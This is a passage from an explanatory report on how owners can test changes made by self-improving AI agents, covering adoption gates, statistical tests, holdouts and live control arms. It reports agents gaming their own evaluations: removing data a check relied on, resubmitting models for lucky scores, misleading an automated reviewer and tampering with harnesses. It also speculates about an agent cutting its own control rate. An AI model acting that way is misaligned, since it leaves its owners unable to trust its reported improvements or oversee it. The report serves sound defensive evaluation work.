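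The test can change along with the agent. Some systems change it on purpose because a fixed test stops being informative once the agent outgrows it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops agents together with the evaluators that judge them. According to *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), the usual mathematical guarantees for learning systems assume that the tasks and the evaluator are fixed independently of the learner, and an agent that produces its own data and evaluator breaks that assumption.

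Suppose an old evaluator gives version A 60 points and version B 64, while a new, more generous one gives them 70 and 71. A log that compares A's old score with B's new one shows a gain of 11 points, but the gain is 4 under the old evaluator and 1 under the new one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes saving frozen candidates and scoring each one with both evaluators and a protected reference that the system can't change. This would show which decisions depend on the choice of evaluator, and whether the new evaluator's decisions agree better with independent outcomes.

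### A system that can edit its own control rate

If *p* is the control rate, the agent's average success rate is

average = rate with the lesson − *p* × (rate with the lesson − rate without it)

If a lesson raises the success rate from 60% to 70%, withholding it from a random 10% of runs as a control lowers the average to 69%. If a self-improvement loop judges its changes by average success and can edit the code that randomly withholds lessons, it will therefore tend to remove the control arms of lessons that currently help. When a lesson does harm, the loop gains by withholding it more often.

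This is an inference from the arithmetic. None of the interference studies described below includes a system cutting its own control rate.

The incentive to remove controls is also weak for a single lesson. Reliably detecting a 1-point difference would take about 67,000 runs, even if they were split equally. An adoption gate that tried each version 500 times and kept the one with the higher score would choose the version without controls only about 63% of the time. The incentive is stronger when the harness withholds many lessons. If 40 lessons each add half a point and each is withheld from 10% of runs, the average run lacks four lessons and loses 2 points.

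A language model could also remove the control arm without any test of average success. While checking the harness for faults, it might find the code that sometimes leaves out a useful lesson, mistake it for a bug and remove it in a single edit. This is speculative too.

Bob proposed a rule that would shrink control arms in a similar way. *Teaching an AI to Improve Its Own Instructions* suggests including each lesson with a probability equal to the bandit's current estimate for it. If the estimate for a lesson reached 95%, only 5% of the matching sessions would run without it. Bob suggested this rule to obtain randomised data, which it would do at first, and nothing in the proposal suggests that Bob was trying to raise the agent's score.

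Self-improving systems have interfered with their evaluation in other ways. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the developers scored agents on how well they prevented the model from inventing the results of tools it had never run. One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 without solving the problem, by removing information the check relied on, which it had been told to leave alone. The best agent that had made honest progress scored 1.67, so a loop that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have discarded it. The developers had hidden the checking code from the system, and *Darwin Godel Machine* reports that such behaviour was more frequent when the code wasn't hidden.

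Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, searched 1,601 automated research runs for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. Resubmission leaves the evaluator intact but biases the comparison. If the scores of identical submissions vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five will be about 3.5 points above the true value on average. In other cases, the agent built training data to resemble the benchmark or tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved its code.

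None of the 39 became a reported result, and only one, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure. But language models both searched for and confirmed them, so the true number may be higher. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Reading the logs may not protect an owner much. In Arcadia Impact's *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often formed wrong impressions. Models that had been working towards a higher score sometimes cheated openly, and the researchers found it hard to predict when.

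The widest survey of such edits is *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026). It used a language model to search the published runs of four self-improving systems and one automated research system for edits that could make results look better without improving the agent, or that broke rules about access and record-keeping. The model flagged at least one such edit in 63.1% of rounds for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 73.6% for Hyperagents and 18.3% for AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows.

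These rates are probably too high. In a test with known answers, the auditing model found 74.9% of the bad edits but also flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would flag 48% of rounds that contained ten harmless edits and no bad ones. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms, because each harmless edit in the test was paired with a bad one that had the same apparent purpose. Still, the audit is better evidence that bad edits occur in many systems than of how often they occur.

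Wang and colleagues also traced the ancestry of the best agents. The final agents of Hyperagents carried an average of 5.2 flagged edits, and those of the Darwin Gödel Machine carried 3.5. Some of these edits dated from the first ten rounds of runs that lasted 80 to 100 rounds. Later versions inherit the code of earlier ones, so an early edit that removed a control arm could also persist.

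## Testing a change before it is kept

The best time to catch a bad edit is before later versions of the agent inherit it. An adoption gate tries to do this in four steps:

1. The agent proposes a change, such as a new lesson or an edit to its prompt.
2. The harness runs the current version and the new version on the same tasks.
3. A fixed rule compares the two sets of results and accepts or rejects the change.
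4. If the rule accepts the change, the new version becomes the current one, and the next proposal has to beat it.

In each test, the current version is the control. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the rule for the third step.

### Keeping whatever scores higher

The most common rule is to keep a change if the score goes up. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, and the harness tests a change that has no effect by running the old and new versions once each on 40 tasks. If the two versions' results are independent, the new version will score higher about 45% of the time, so the system would adopt about 14 out of 30 such changes.

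*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often an agent keeps changes that don't help. Small Qwen language models solved school maths problems, while another model proposed edits to their prompts. The gate, which decided whether to keep each edit, used the same 40 problems in every round. After each decision, ZayxShawn compared the two versions of the prompt on 120 fresh problems and counted an adopted edit as false if accuracy didn't rise. In the main experiment, no large improvement was available. A gate that kept any edit with a higher score adopted between 13 and 21 edits per run, depending on the model, and 72% to 100% of them were false by this measure. Gates based on a statistical test adopted fewer than one edit per run.

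A false change isn't necessarily harmful. The largest model adopted about 13 changes per run, all of them false, and lost no accuracy. The smallest adopted about 21 and lost 4.9 percentage points. The mid-sized model lost 3.1 points on average, but its three runs differed so much that the loss could be due to chance.

ZayxShawn also planted a damaging instruction in the prompt, so that removing it was a real improvement. The statistical gates adopted only that removal. The simple rule adopted three or more changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. But when the planted instruction did less damage, the simple rule gained 18 points and the PACE gate gained 14. A strict gate can therefore miss enough real improvements to outweigh the benefit of rejecting false ones.

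### Checking after every task

Stopping a test as soon as the evidence is clear saves runs. But checking the results repeatedly raises the false positive rate of an ordinary significance test from 5% to about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks and about 37% with 100.

An anytime-valid test keeps the false positive rate below a chosen limit however often the owner looks. The version in PACE works like a series of bets. The harness runs both versions on one task after another and ignores tasks where both succeed or both fail. If the change does nothing, each remaining task is equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. The gate starts with an imaginary $1 and bets half its money on the new version at every disagreement:

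- if the new version wins, money = money × 1.5
- if the old version wins, money = money × 0.5

The gate accepts the change when it has $20. If the tasks run out first, it rejects the change. Here is an invented test in which the new version loses only the third disagreement:

| Disagreement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | new | new | old | new | new | new | new | new | new | new | new |
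| Money ($) | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 8.54 | 12.81 | 19.22 | 28.83 |

The gate accepts the change after the eleventh disagreement. If the versions disagree on 30% of tasks, this takes about 37 tasks.

Checking after every bet does not raise the false positive rate above 5%. Suppose the owner tests 1,000 useless changes, starting each test with $1. Every bet is fair, because the money is equally likely to grow or shrink by 50%, so the total stays at $1,000 on average, no matter when each test stops. The owner accepts a change only if its test reaches at least $20, and no test can fall below $0. If more than 50 changes were accepted on average, the total would therefore average more than $1,000, which is impossible. So at most 5% of useless changes pass on average. To set a different limit, the owner divides $1 by the desired false positive rate, so a 1% limit requires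 $100.

But the gate requires strong evidence. Even a new version that wins every disagreement with the old one needs eight wins to pass, since seven give only 1.5⁷, or about 17.1. If each of ZayxShawn's 40 problems counts once, a new version can pass only if it solves at least eight more problems than the old one, a lead of 20 percentage points. The near-absence of adopted changes is therefore less impressive, because the gate would also have rejected most real improvements of five or ten points.

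More tasks don't always solve this. If a change wins 60% of disagreements, betting half the money each time tends to shrink the total, because a loss reduces it by a larger factor than a win increases it. The money then has slightly less than an even chance of ever reaching $20, however many tasks the owner runs. With bets of one fifth, it would typically reach $20 after about 150 disagreements. An owner who expects small improvements should therefore choose small bets and a large test set.

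The 5% limit also applies to each proposal separately, so an agent that tests 200 useless changes could adopt as many as ten on average.

### How a test set wears out

A gate that uses the same tasks every round can also keep lessons that help only on those tasks. Suppose the owner's agent writes 20 useless lessons. Each one changes the outcome on about 4% of tasks, and is as likely to turn a failure into a success as the reverse. On a fixed set of 100 test tasks, some lessons will raise the score because of which tasks happen to be in the set. If the gate keeps every lesson that does so, it will keep about eight, and if their effects add up, the test score will rise by about 15 points. On live work, the lessons have no net effect. Running the same 100 tasks again wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the lessons do help on those tasks.

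An agent that sees the test results can fit the test even faster. If a task failed because of an unusual date format, the agent might write a lesson that helps with that task and little else. On test tasks where the results differ with and without the lesson, the version with the lesson is then more likely to win, so the bets in PACE are no longer fair. ZayxShawn's proof covers each proposal when it has its own stream of test results, and leaves the effect of repeatedly reusing the test set to experiment.

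The simplest remedy is held-out selection, in which the gate tests each change on tasks that weren't used to write it. The gate of Pham and colleagues does this. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Harness as using both a development set and a held-out set. A change can be kept only if it raises the total score on at least one set and lowers it on neither. But if the gate uses the same held-out set every round, its decisions gradually reveal which kinds of changes score well on that set.

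Two methods from 2015 limit how much each test reveals. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout draws on differential privacy, which adds noise so that no answer depends much on any single item. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, releases a new score only when an entry is significantly better than the best so far.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, build on these ideas with REUSE, a gate whose only feedback to the agent is which change it accepted, if any, with no scores or results for individual tasks. If the agent makes one proposal per round, there are only eight possible sequences of yes and no after three rounds, so its fourth proposal must be one of at most eight. Each of these depends only on the agent's own practice data and random choices, not on the test tasks. The gate can therefore correct for testing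 eight proposals instead of one by requiring correspondingly stronger evidence.

The number of possible sequences grows quickly, but it stays smaller when the gate accepts few changes. In round *t*, after *p* acceptances, there are C(*t* − 1, *p*) ways to place those acceptances among the earlier rounds. With one proposal per round, the significance threshold is

threshold = 0.05/(*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*))

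The first two factors in the denominator divide the 5% among all rounds and all numbers of acceptances, so the total never exceeds 5%, however long the agent runs. In round 10, after two acceptances, there are 36 possible sequences and the threshold is about one in a million. To meet it, a new version would have to win about 20 disagreements without losing any.

In return, the owner gets a stronger guarantee than PACE offers. With probability at least 95%, every change the gate accepts during the whole run is a real improvement on the kind of task the test set represents. This holds only if the test set is a random sample of those tasks and nothing else about it reaches the agent. The agent therefore can't study its test failures, so the owner needs separate practice tasks for it to learn from.

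Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that predicts forest types from map data. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to the program's settings. Sun and colleagues ran every gate 30 times with test sets of 2,000 examples and checked the accepted changes on 50,000 others:

| Gate | Final gain in accuracy (points) | Changes accepted per run | False changes in 30 runs |
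|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best scorer if it improves | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Separate 5% test for each proposal | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 5% divided equally among all 1,600 tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

The second gate is a simplified stand-in for PACE that uses all the examples at once instead of stopping early. With 10,000 examples, the gaps in accuracy nearly disappeared, and all four gates gained between 6.90 and 7.23 points. REUSE still accepted no false changes, while the simple rule accepted 71.

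Keeping the best scorer let through many changes that were not real improvements, but the final program was as good as the one from REUSE. The final program's test score overstated the total gain by 0.43 points with 2,000 examples and by 0.15 with 10,000. In this experiment, reusing the test set made the record of improvements unreliable but did little harm to the program. Sun and colleagues tested settings for a classifier, not an agent that edits its own prompts or code. Such an agent could do far worse with 40 test tasks and detailed feedback.

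### Protecting what already works

A change can fix the failure that prompted it and break something else. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate built to catch this. When an agent fails, it writes a rule to prevent the failure. The harness then replays up to three failed sessions and up to two protected sessions, in which some scores had been good. It keeps the rule if the target score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by at least 0.05 in a failed session and no score in any session falls by that much. The agent can't edit the gate, the scoring or the stored sessions.

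Across 16 experiments with app, command-line and customer-service tasks, agents proposed 2,306 rules and the harness rejected 1,062, including 383 based on replay. In 211 of those 383 cases (55%), the rule fixed its target failure but damaged protected behaviour, so a gate that checked only the target failure would have accepted it.

Chance may explain many of these conflicts, because the harness compares each replay with the original session's score. Suppose an agent succeeds on each of two tasks half the time, and a new rule affects neither. The harness picks one task because the agent failed it in the original session and the other because the agent succeeded. On replay, the first task has a 50% chance of succeeding and seeming fixed, and the second has a 50% chance of failing and seeming damaged. Both will happen in a quarter of tests. Replaying the same sessions without the new rule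 would show how much of the 55% comes from chance, but Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how closely repeated replays agree.

Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, avoid the problem by running the current version again alongside each new one. Their agent works with simulated electronic health records and keeps a small library of skills. After each batch of tasks, the model proposes up to four additions, edits or removals. The gate tries them on up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which the agent had failed and half of which it had passed. A change must satisfy two conditions:

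(fixes with the change − fixes without it) − (regressions with the change − regressions without it) > 0

regressions with the change ≤ regressions without it

A fix is a task that failed before the change and now passes, and a regression is a task that passed before and now fails. A change that fixes five tasks and breaks two fails the second condition, even though three more tasks pass overall.

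On MedAgentBench, a benchmark of such record-keeping tasks, the agent using gpt-oss-120b succeeded 40.6% of the time without skills and 88.8% with this gate. When Moll and colleagues ran the same tests but chose an edit at random, the success rate was 67.2%. Letting the model choose its favourite edit gave 70.8%. The extra computation was the same in each case, so most of the improvement over these versions must come from using the test results. Removing only the limit on regressions lowered the success rate to 81.8%. Each comparison used three runs, and results varied by up to 14 points between runs, but the gap between the full gate and random choice is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

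The GRASP gate is close to the "keep it if the score rose" rule that did so badly in ZayxShawn's main experiment. The results probably differed because the health-record agent had nearly 50 points to gain, so a change that scored higher was often a real improvement, while the maths agents had almost nothing to gain. A lenient gate suits an agent still learning the basics of its job, but the owner needs a stricter one later, when most proposals are useless.

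Another way to protect existing behaviour is to look for tasks where a lesson is likely to fail. For example, the rule that an agent should always supply a non-empty answer can look good if it is never tested on tasks that expect no answer. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the agent must state when a lesson applies, what it changes and what effect to expect. The gate then tests the lesson on 8 tasks where it should help, 16 possible counterexamples and 16 tasks that the agent already solves. It requires an average gain of at least 3 points on the first group, failures on no more than 5% of the second, and an average loss of no more than 1 point on the third. One failure in 16 would exceed the 5% limit, so the lesson can't fail on any of the counterexamples.

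In one run, this gate accepted 104 of 380 lessons. It rejected another 101 that had passed the test of usefulness but failed on an average of 23% of their counterexamples. The gate can also narrow when a promising lesson applies and retest it once. Tang and colleagues classed 3.6% of accepted lessons as harmful, compared with 10.6% when they left out the counterexamples. But a test of 16 tasks can miss a fairly common fault. A lesson that fails on 10% of such tasks still has about an 18% chance of passing all 16.

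### Good changes that fail the test

Cai and colleagues work out how much a change must fix to be worth adopting. Their rule is

overall gain ≥ gain from failed tasks − share of tasks that succeed × average change on those tasks

The average change counts improvements and losses alike, so the rule treats every change as a loss. Suppose the owner's agent fails 40% of its runs, and a lesson fixes a tenth of those failures. That adds 4 percentage points to the overall success rate. If success rates on the other 60% of runs change by at most 5 points on average, those runs can lower the overall rate by at most 3 points, so the lesson still raises it by at least 1 point.

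This rule becomes harder to satisfy as the agent improves. If the agent failed only 4% of its runs, a lesson that fixed every failure would add 4 points, but the possible loss on the other 96% would be 4.8. The gate would reject the lesson even if it broke nothing. Measuring the actual losses, instead of assuming the worst case, lets the agent keep improving, but smaller gains need more runs to confirm. The owner also has to collect new examples of failures and successes after every adopted change, because the old ones describe the previous version.

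In an experiment with data-science programming problems, Cai and colleagues generated 288 proposals using three methods. When they tested the proposals repeatedly on separate tasks, 26% to 38.5% met the target for a worthwhile change, depending on the method. The gate, which had 48 test tasks, accepted only two of the 288. Some of the rejected proposals that met the target probably did so by luck, but at least one was a real improvement. The gate estimated that proposal's gain from failed tasks at 14.6 points, but rejected it because the lower end of the margin of error was 3.8, below the required 5. In later runs on the separate tasks, the lower end of the margin of error for its overall gain was 5.6 points.

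If a gate rejects every change, the agent may still be proposing good ones. Testing some of the rejected changes on more tasks would help show whether the proposals were poor or the gate was too strict.

### Can a gate replace a standing control arm?

If every change helped when the system adopted it, an owner might reasonably ask why a tenth of live work should still go without those changes. A gate that uses paired practice runs also needs less than a fifth as many runs as a live experiment with a 10% control rate, and it exposes no users to harmful changes during testing.

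A gate measures a change's effect on its test tasks, which may differ from live work. Suppose a lesson raises the success rate on repairs by 10 percentage points and lowers it on new work by 5. A test set built from past failures might be 80% repairs, so the gate would measure a gain of 7 points. If live work is half repairs, the real gain is 2.5 points. If repairs later fall to 20% of live work, the lesson lowers the overall success rate by 2 points, but the gate's record still shows a gain of 7.

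Moll and colleagues found that passing a gate is often weak evidence of better performance elsewhere. When they added their gate to five other methods for learning from experience, all five improved on familiar kinds of task, by 1.6 to 15 points, but the average change on unfamiliar kinds was −0.1. Their own method did improve on unfamiliar kinds of task, which they attribute to its small library, where the agent can edit or remove old skills. But when they moved skills that had passed the gate on MedAgentBench to another health-record benchmark with different tools, the success rate was 47.2%, compared with 51.5% without any skills.

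Changes that pass individually can also do harm together. Tayebati and colleagues ran each agent twice through the same tasks in the same order, once with the self-healing harness and once without it. With one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the harness raised the average AppWorld score by 0.017 over the first quarter of the tasks but lowered it by 0.016 over the last quarter. Meanwhile, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and every rule had passed the gate. Tayebati and colleagues suggest the rules may have conflicted, or so much extra text may have distracted the model.

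The harness had a second check for this problem, which replayed stored sessions with all the active rules. But it covered only sessions in which something had gone wrong, and looked for drops of at least 0.05 in individual scores, so it could miss a small decline spread over many tasks. Only the parallel runs without the harness, which served as a control arm for the whole collection of rules, revealed the decline.

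Chance could explain this decline. Tayebati and colleagues tracked five combinations of model and benchmark, and the decline in this one had a p-value of 0.02. If nothing had changed over time in any of the five, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one result this extreme. In three of the other four, the harness's advantage grew or held steady.

Theoretical work also supports limiting the size of an agent's library of lessons, as well as testing each addition. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) considers a learner that fits curves to data and may add another term to its formula whenever this improves its immediate results. Without a limit on the number of terms, the curve can eventually fit almost any pattern in the data, including accidental ones. The paper proves that improvement on validation data does not guarantee that such a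 system keeps learning reliably, and proposes a cap on complexity that depends on the amount of data. The proof assumes that the kind of task never changes, and it doesn't give a maximum number of lessons.

A standing control arm might not have caught the decline on AppWorld either. If the owner's lessons lowered the success rate by 1.6 points, from 60% to 58.4%, detecting the loss with 10% of runs in the control arm would take about 82,000 live runs, or more than a year and a half. Paired runs on practice tasks would detect the loss sooner if it also occurred on those tasks. A live control arm is more useful for larger failures that the practice tasks miss, such as a model update that turns helpful lessons into harmful ones.

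A gate can therefore replace a standing control arm only if the owner draws fresh test tasks from current live work and keeps comparing the agent with and without all its lessons, especially after a change of model. These repeated tests would themselves be a control arm, run on copies of the work. The owner still needs live control runs for work that can't be copied, such as a negotiation with a customer whose replies depend on what the agent writes.

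## Methods for keeping a control arm

A control arm on live work can fail because the control rate falls to zero, the log is faulty, the arms share a memory store, or a switch does nothing. No single method prevents all of these failures. Most of the methods below come from health trials and online services, and researchers have tried only some of them on agents.

| Method | Loss it prevents | Main cost | Where people have tried it |
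|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum control rate outside the agent's reach | The rate drifts or the system cuts it | Some runs always lack a useful change | Health apps, but apparently not self-editing agents |
| Planned schedule for lowering the rate | Early luck decides the rate | More control runs at the start | In part, one health app |
| Arm drawn and logged before the run | Runs end up in the wrong arm or have unknown propensities | A small program and its upkeep | Health apps, and simple versions in agents |
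| Frozen reference version | Nobody measures the total effect of many changes | Upkeep of an old version | Online services, and agents on benchmarks |
| Forks from a saved state | Too few comparable control runs | Extra runs and a copy of the environment | Agents in offline tests |
| Alarms | Faults go unnoticed | Some false alarms | Online services, and some agent experiments |

### A minimum rate the agent cannot edit

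The owner can move the random draw out of the harness and into a small separate program. At the start of each run, the harness asks this program which arm to use. The program runs under an account that the agent can't write to, and it holds the limits. If a bandit algorithm or the self-improvement loop proposes a control rate, the program applies

control rate used = max(minimum, min(maximum, proposed rate))

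With limits of 10% and 90%, a proposal of 30% stands and a proposal of 1% becomes 10%.

Telling the agent to leave the rate alone is much weaker protection. Jarmak discusses an incident in which the same failure could reach both a database and its recovery data, and points out that a warning in a prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's abilities. Programs outside the loop can also change settings. An O'Reilly article describes how a linter, a program that tidies code, changed a training setting in an automated research loop. The article recommends locks and checksums (short codes that change whenever a file's contents change).

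The best precedent for fixed limits comes from micro-randomised trials of health apps. Everyone in such a trial has the app, which repeatedly decides at random whether to send a prompt, so the same person contributes to both arms, much as one agent does. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version of HeartSteps, an app that encourages people with mildly raised blood pressure to be more active. An algorithm decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion and learns from the steps people take in the next half hour. However strongly the data favour one choice, the algorithm must send a suggestion with a probability of at least 10% and withhold one with a probability of at least 20%.

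Liao and colleagues give two reasons for these limits: analysts can still estimate effects after the trial, and the algorithm keeps learning instead of settling on one choice. The second reason mattered because, in data from the first version, suggestions had less effect the longer people had been in the study, and an algorithm that stopped trying the alternative would not have detected this.

Later trials used similar limits. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024) kept the probability of a prompt between 20% and 80% for the 122 participants using MiWaves, an app for young adults who use cannabis. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) used limits of 10% and 90% in simulations of an app that prompts people to brush their teeth. In both cases the scientific team set the limits, not the algorithm.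 With a minimum of 20%, a control run counts at most five times in a propensity-weighted estimate, and with a minimum of 10%, at most ten times.

These trials show that limits are practical in live use, but none of the algorithms could rewrite its own program. In the closest evidence from agents, the Darwin Gödel Machine interfered with its evaluation less often when its developers hid the checking code.

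Even when the agent cannot change the control rate, it could copy the text of a lesson into its main prompt. The separate program would still assign 10% of runs to the control arm, but those runs would now have the lesson too. The owner needs an alarm that detects this copying.

### Lowering the rate on a schedule

An owner may reasonably want many control runs while a lesson is new and fewer later. If the owner sets the dates for reducing them in advance, early luck can't influence the rate of control runs. The HeartSteps trial did something similar. *Did we personalize?* (2023) reports that the trial's 91 users received suggestions with fixed probabilities for the first week, before the learning algorithm took over.

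For the owner's 1,000 weekly runs, a schedule could start with an even split, drop to 20% in the second week and stay at 10% from the third. The table compares its margins of error with those from a constant 10%, for a lesson that changes a success rate of around 55%:

| After week | Control rate that week | 95% margin with the schedule | 95% margin at a constant 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | ±6.2 points | ±10.3 points |
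| 2 | 20% | ±4.8 points | ±7.3 points |
| 3 | 10% | ±4.4 points | ±5.9 points |

If the lesson adds ten points, the schedule loses 80 successes over the three weeks instead of 30. If the lesson takes away ten points, the owner has a good chance of finding out after one week. The margins assume that the lesson's effect stays the same and that the owner compares the arms within each week before combining the differences. Pooling the weeks would bring back the false gains from a falling control rate.

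Some owners will want the rate to respond to results. MiWaves shows how to make the response gradual. If *x* is the estimated benefit of a prompt, on a scale where engagement with the app runs from 0 to 3, then

probability of a prompt = 0.2 + 0.6/(1 + 5*e*^(−21.053*x*))

The probability is 30% when the estimate is zero, about 57% when it is 0.1, and about 76% when it is 0.2. The algorithm averages this over its uncertainty about *x*. Under ordinary Thompson sampling, small differences in early data can produce very different probabilities. Ghosh and colleagues chose the smooth curve so that repeating the trial would produce similar ones. Nobody has compared such a curve with a fixed schedule in a self-improving agent. The fixed schedule is easier to analyse, so it is the safer choice unless control runs are very expensive.

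A pilot run can show whether the planned rates are sensible. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) reports that the designers of the first HeartSteps trial raised the average from two suggestions a day to three after a pilot. They made this change before the trial began, so the new probabilities applied to all of its data.

### Drawing and recording the arm before the run

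The separate program should write a record as soon as it makes the draw, before anyone can know the run's outcome. It should include the run's identifier and start time, the kind of task, the exact version of the lesson, the propensity and the arm. Later the harness adds the outcome and whether the lesson reached the prompt.

*When the flag flips mid-wave* shows why a session's start time matters. Bob wanted to compare sessions from before and after he switched on a new feature. Several sessions ran at once, each for 20 to 30 minutes, and the log recorded when each one ended. Sessions that started before the switch and ended after it therefore looked as if they had run with the feature. If five of the first 30 sessions after a switch are misclassified this way, the comparison understates the real effect by a sixth. Bob had to work out most start times afterwards because few of the records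 contained them.

Drawing arms well ahead also protects the experiment when the system breaks down. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, the tooth-brushing app, which 79 people each used for 70 days. Every morning the system drew a complete 70-day schedule of prompts for each person, and the phone fetched it when the person opened the app. The service failed for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 people, and for two days in January 2024, affecting 24. Their phones kept using the last schedule they had received, so the prompts remained random.

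The team had also decided in advance that if the system couldn't draw a proper schedule, it would send each prompt with a probability of 50%. The system used this fallback three times. Many agent harnesses would instead include the lesson whenever the program that assigns arms doesn't respond, which leaves no control arm until somebody repairs the fault. An owner should have the harness fall back on a stored list of random assignments.

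Randomizing carefully doesn't help if the system loses the results. Oralytics saved the data for seven of its 79 participants incorrectly because of an engineering fault, and Trella and colleagues had to exclude those participants from their analysis.

The owner can make the log easier to check by assigning arms with a formula that takes the run's identifier and a secret key and gives results that look random. Anyone with the key can later recompute every assignment and find altered records. An agent without the key can't predict its arm. This takes little work, but the owner must keep the key out of files the agent can read.

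### A frozen reference version

To measure the total effect of a year of changes, the owner needs an old version that still runs. Online services use long-term holdout groups for this. Users in a holdout keep the product as it was when the holdout began and take no part in other experiments. Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, says a holdout is typically 1% to 5% of traffic. It recommends using one instead of adding up the estimates for separate changes, which tend to be too high.

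Keeping a control arm is less common for AI features, according to tianpan.co's *The Missing Arm* (2026). The post describes products in which every experiment compares two versions that both include the AI, so after eighteen months nobody has tested the product without it. It recommends a long-running holdout of 1% to 2%. This is a personal blog's account of common practice, not a survey.

These percentages are too small for the owner of an agent to copy. A 1% holdout gives a service with a million weekly users 10,000 people, but it would give the owner only ten runs.

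Suppose the owner saves the agent's prompts, lessons and code in January and keeps running them on a tenth of the work. By June the agent uses a better language model. If the January version still uses the old model, the performance gap between the versions includes the benefit of the new model. Running the January version on the current model removes this benefit from the comparison. It also lets the experiment continue if the provider withdraws the old model.

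The memory store is harder to freeze. Romitelli admits his control arm changes during an experiment because his platform keeps updating its estimates of how useful each document is. He suggests freezing these estimates until the experiment ends. The owner could do the same by giving the reference version a read-only copy of January's store.

A read-only copy of the notes goes out of date. If a customer moves office in March, the reference version will still have the old address, and the measured gap will include the benefit of current notes. That benefit belongs in the estimate if the owner wants to know whether remembering things helps. If the owner wants to know only whether a new way of writing notes is better, the reference version should keep adding notes to its own store in the old way. A small arm then collects fewer notes, which is why Brennan and colleagues mention comparing two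 equally small arms.

Saving the memory itself is safer than planning to rebuild it later. Jarmak recommends keeping an unalterable record of what happened and deriving the memory from it, so that a bad rewrite doesn't destroy the only copy. But if a language model derives the memory, the rebuilt version may differ from the original.

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) ran agents with ten kinds of memory through 50 to 200 sessions of generated conversations. In some runs they replaced the model that maintains the memory partway through, and a paired run without the replacement served as the control. At intervals the agent answered questions from its memory without changing it, so the tests did not affect later sessions. After the replacement, memories that the model maintained by rewriting them lost facts they had previously kept, while stores that the agent searched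 were almost unaffected.

Accuracy tended to fall over time even without the replacement, so Zhu and colleagues needed the paired runs to distinguish the damage it caused from ordinary forgetting. Their program can also reproduce a set of conversations exactly, which no owner can do with live work.

The scoring should stay fixed along with the reference version. *Propose, Don't Judge* (2026) tested language-model agents that look for patterns useful to investors. It compared six memory conditions, including no memory and shuffled memory, and scored them all with one frozen evaluator. No arm differed detectably from the arm with full memory, and all of them scored within 0.0025 of it. If each arm had used its own evaluator, differences in scoring could have hidden this null result.

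### Forks from a saved state

Just before a lesson would enter an agent's prompt, the harness can save the full state of the run and continue it twice, once with the lesson and once without. Both branches share the same task and history, which removes most of the differences that make separate runs hard to compare. Forking late also saves computation. If a 30-step run forks after step 20, the pair needs 40 steps instead of 60.

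*DriftGuard* (2026) uses forks to find memories that mislead agents. Before each action, it splits the run into two branches, neutralises one retrieved memory in one of them, and continues both with the same model, tools, saved environment and random seed. This takes a lot of compute. If an agent retrieves five memories before each of 20 actions, testing every one separately would take 100 extra branches. *DriftGuard* therefore forks runs only offline, and uses the results to train a second model that predicts a memory's risk from information available before the agent acts.

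Such a predictor takes little compute in live use, but its predictions aren't control runs. If the agent's model or tasks change, the predictor may be wrong, and detecting that would require new forks.

Sharing a random seed between the two branches helps less than one might expect, because an extra lesson changes the model's probabilities for the next word, and the branches can diverge after the first word that differs. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* notes that the benefit of shared random inputs depends on how a system turns them into results. A single pair is therefore weak evidence about a lesson's effect, and the owner needs many pairs or several repeats of each.

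*ConMem* (2026) compares a single answer produced with a particular memory to one produced without it. A judge sees the two answers in random order and states a preference. A separate judgment determines whether the answer used the memory, and if it didn't, *ConMem* records the effect as neutral. This avoids attributing ordinary variation between answers to the memory. It could also miss real effects, because text in a prompt can change an answer without appearing in it, as Tank and Nama suspected with their skill descriptions.

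Forks also work badly when other people are involved, because at least one branch has to run in a copy of the environment with a simulated customer, and the comparison is then only as accurate as the simulation. Forks suit coding tasks, searches, and work too rare to give the live control arm enough runs.

### Alarms

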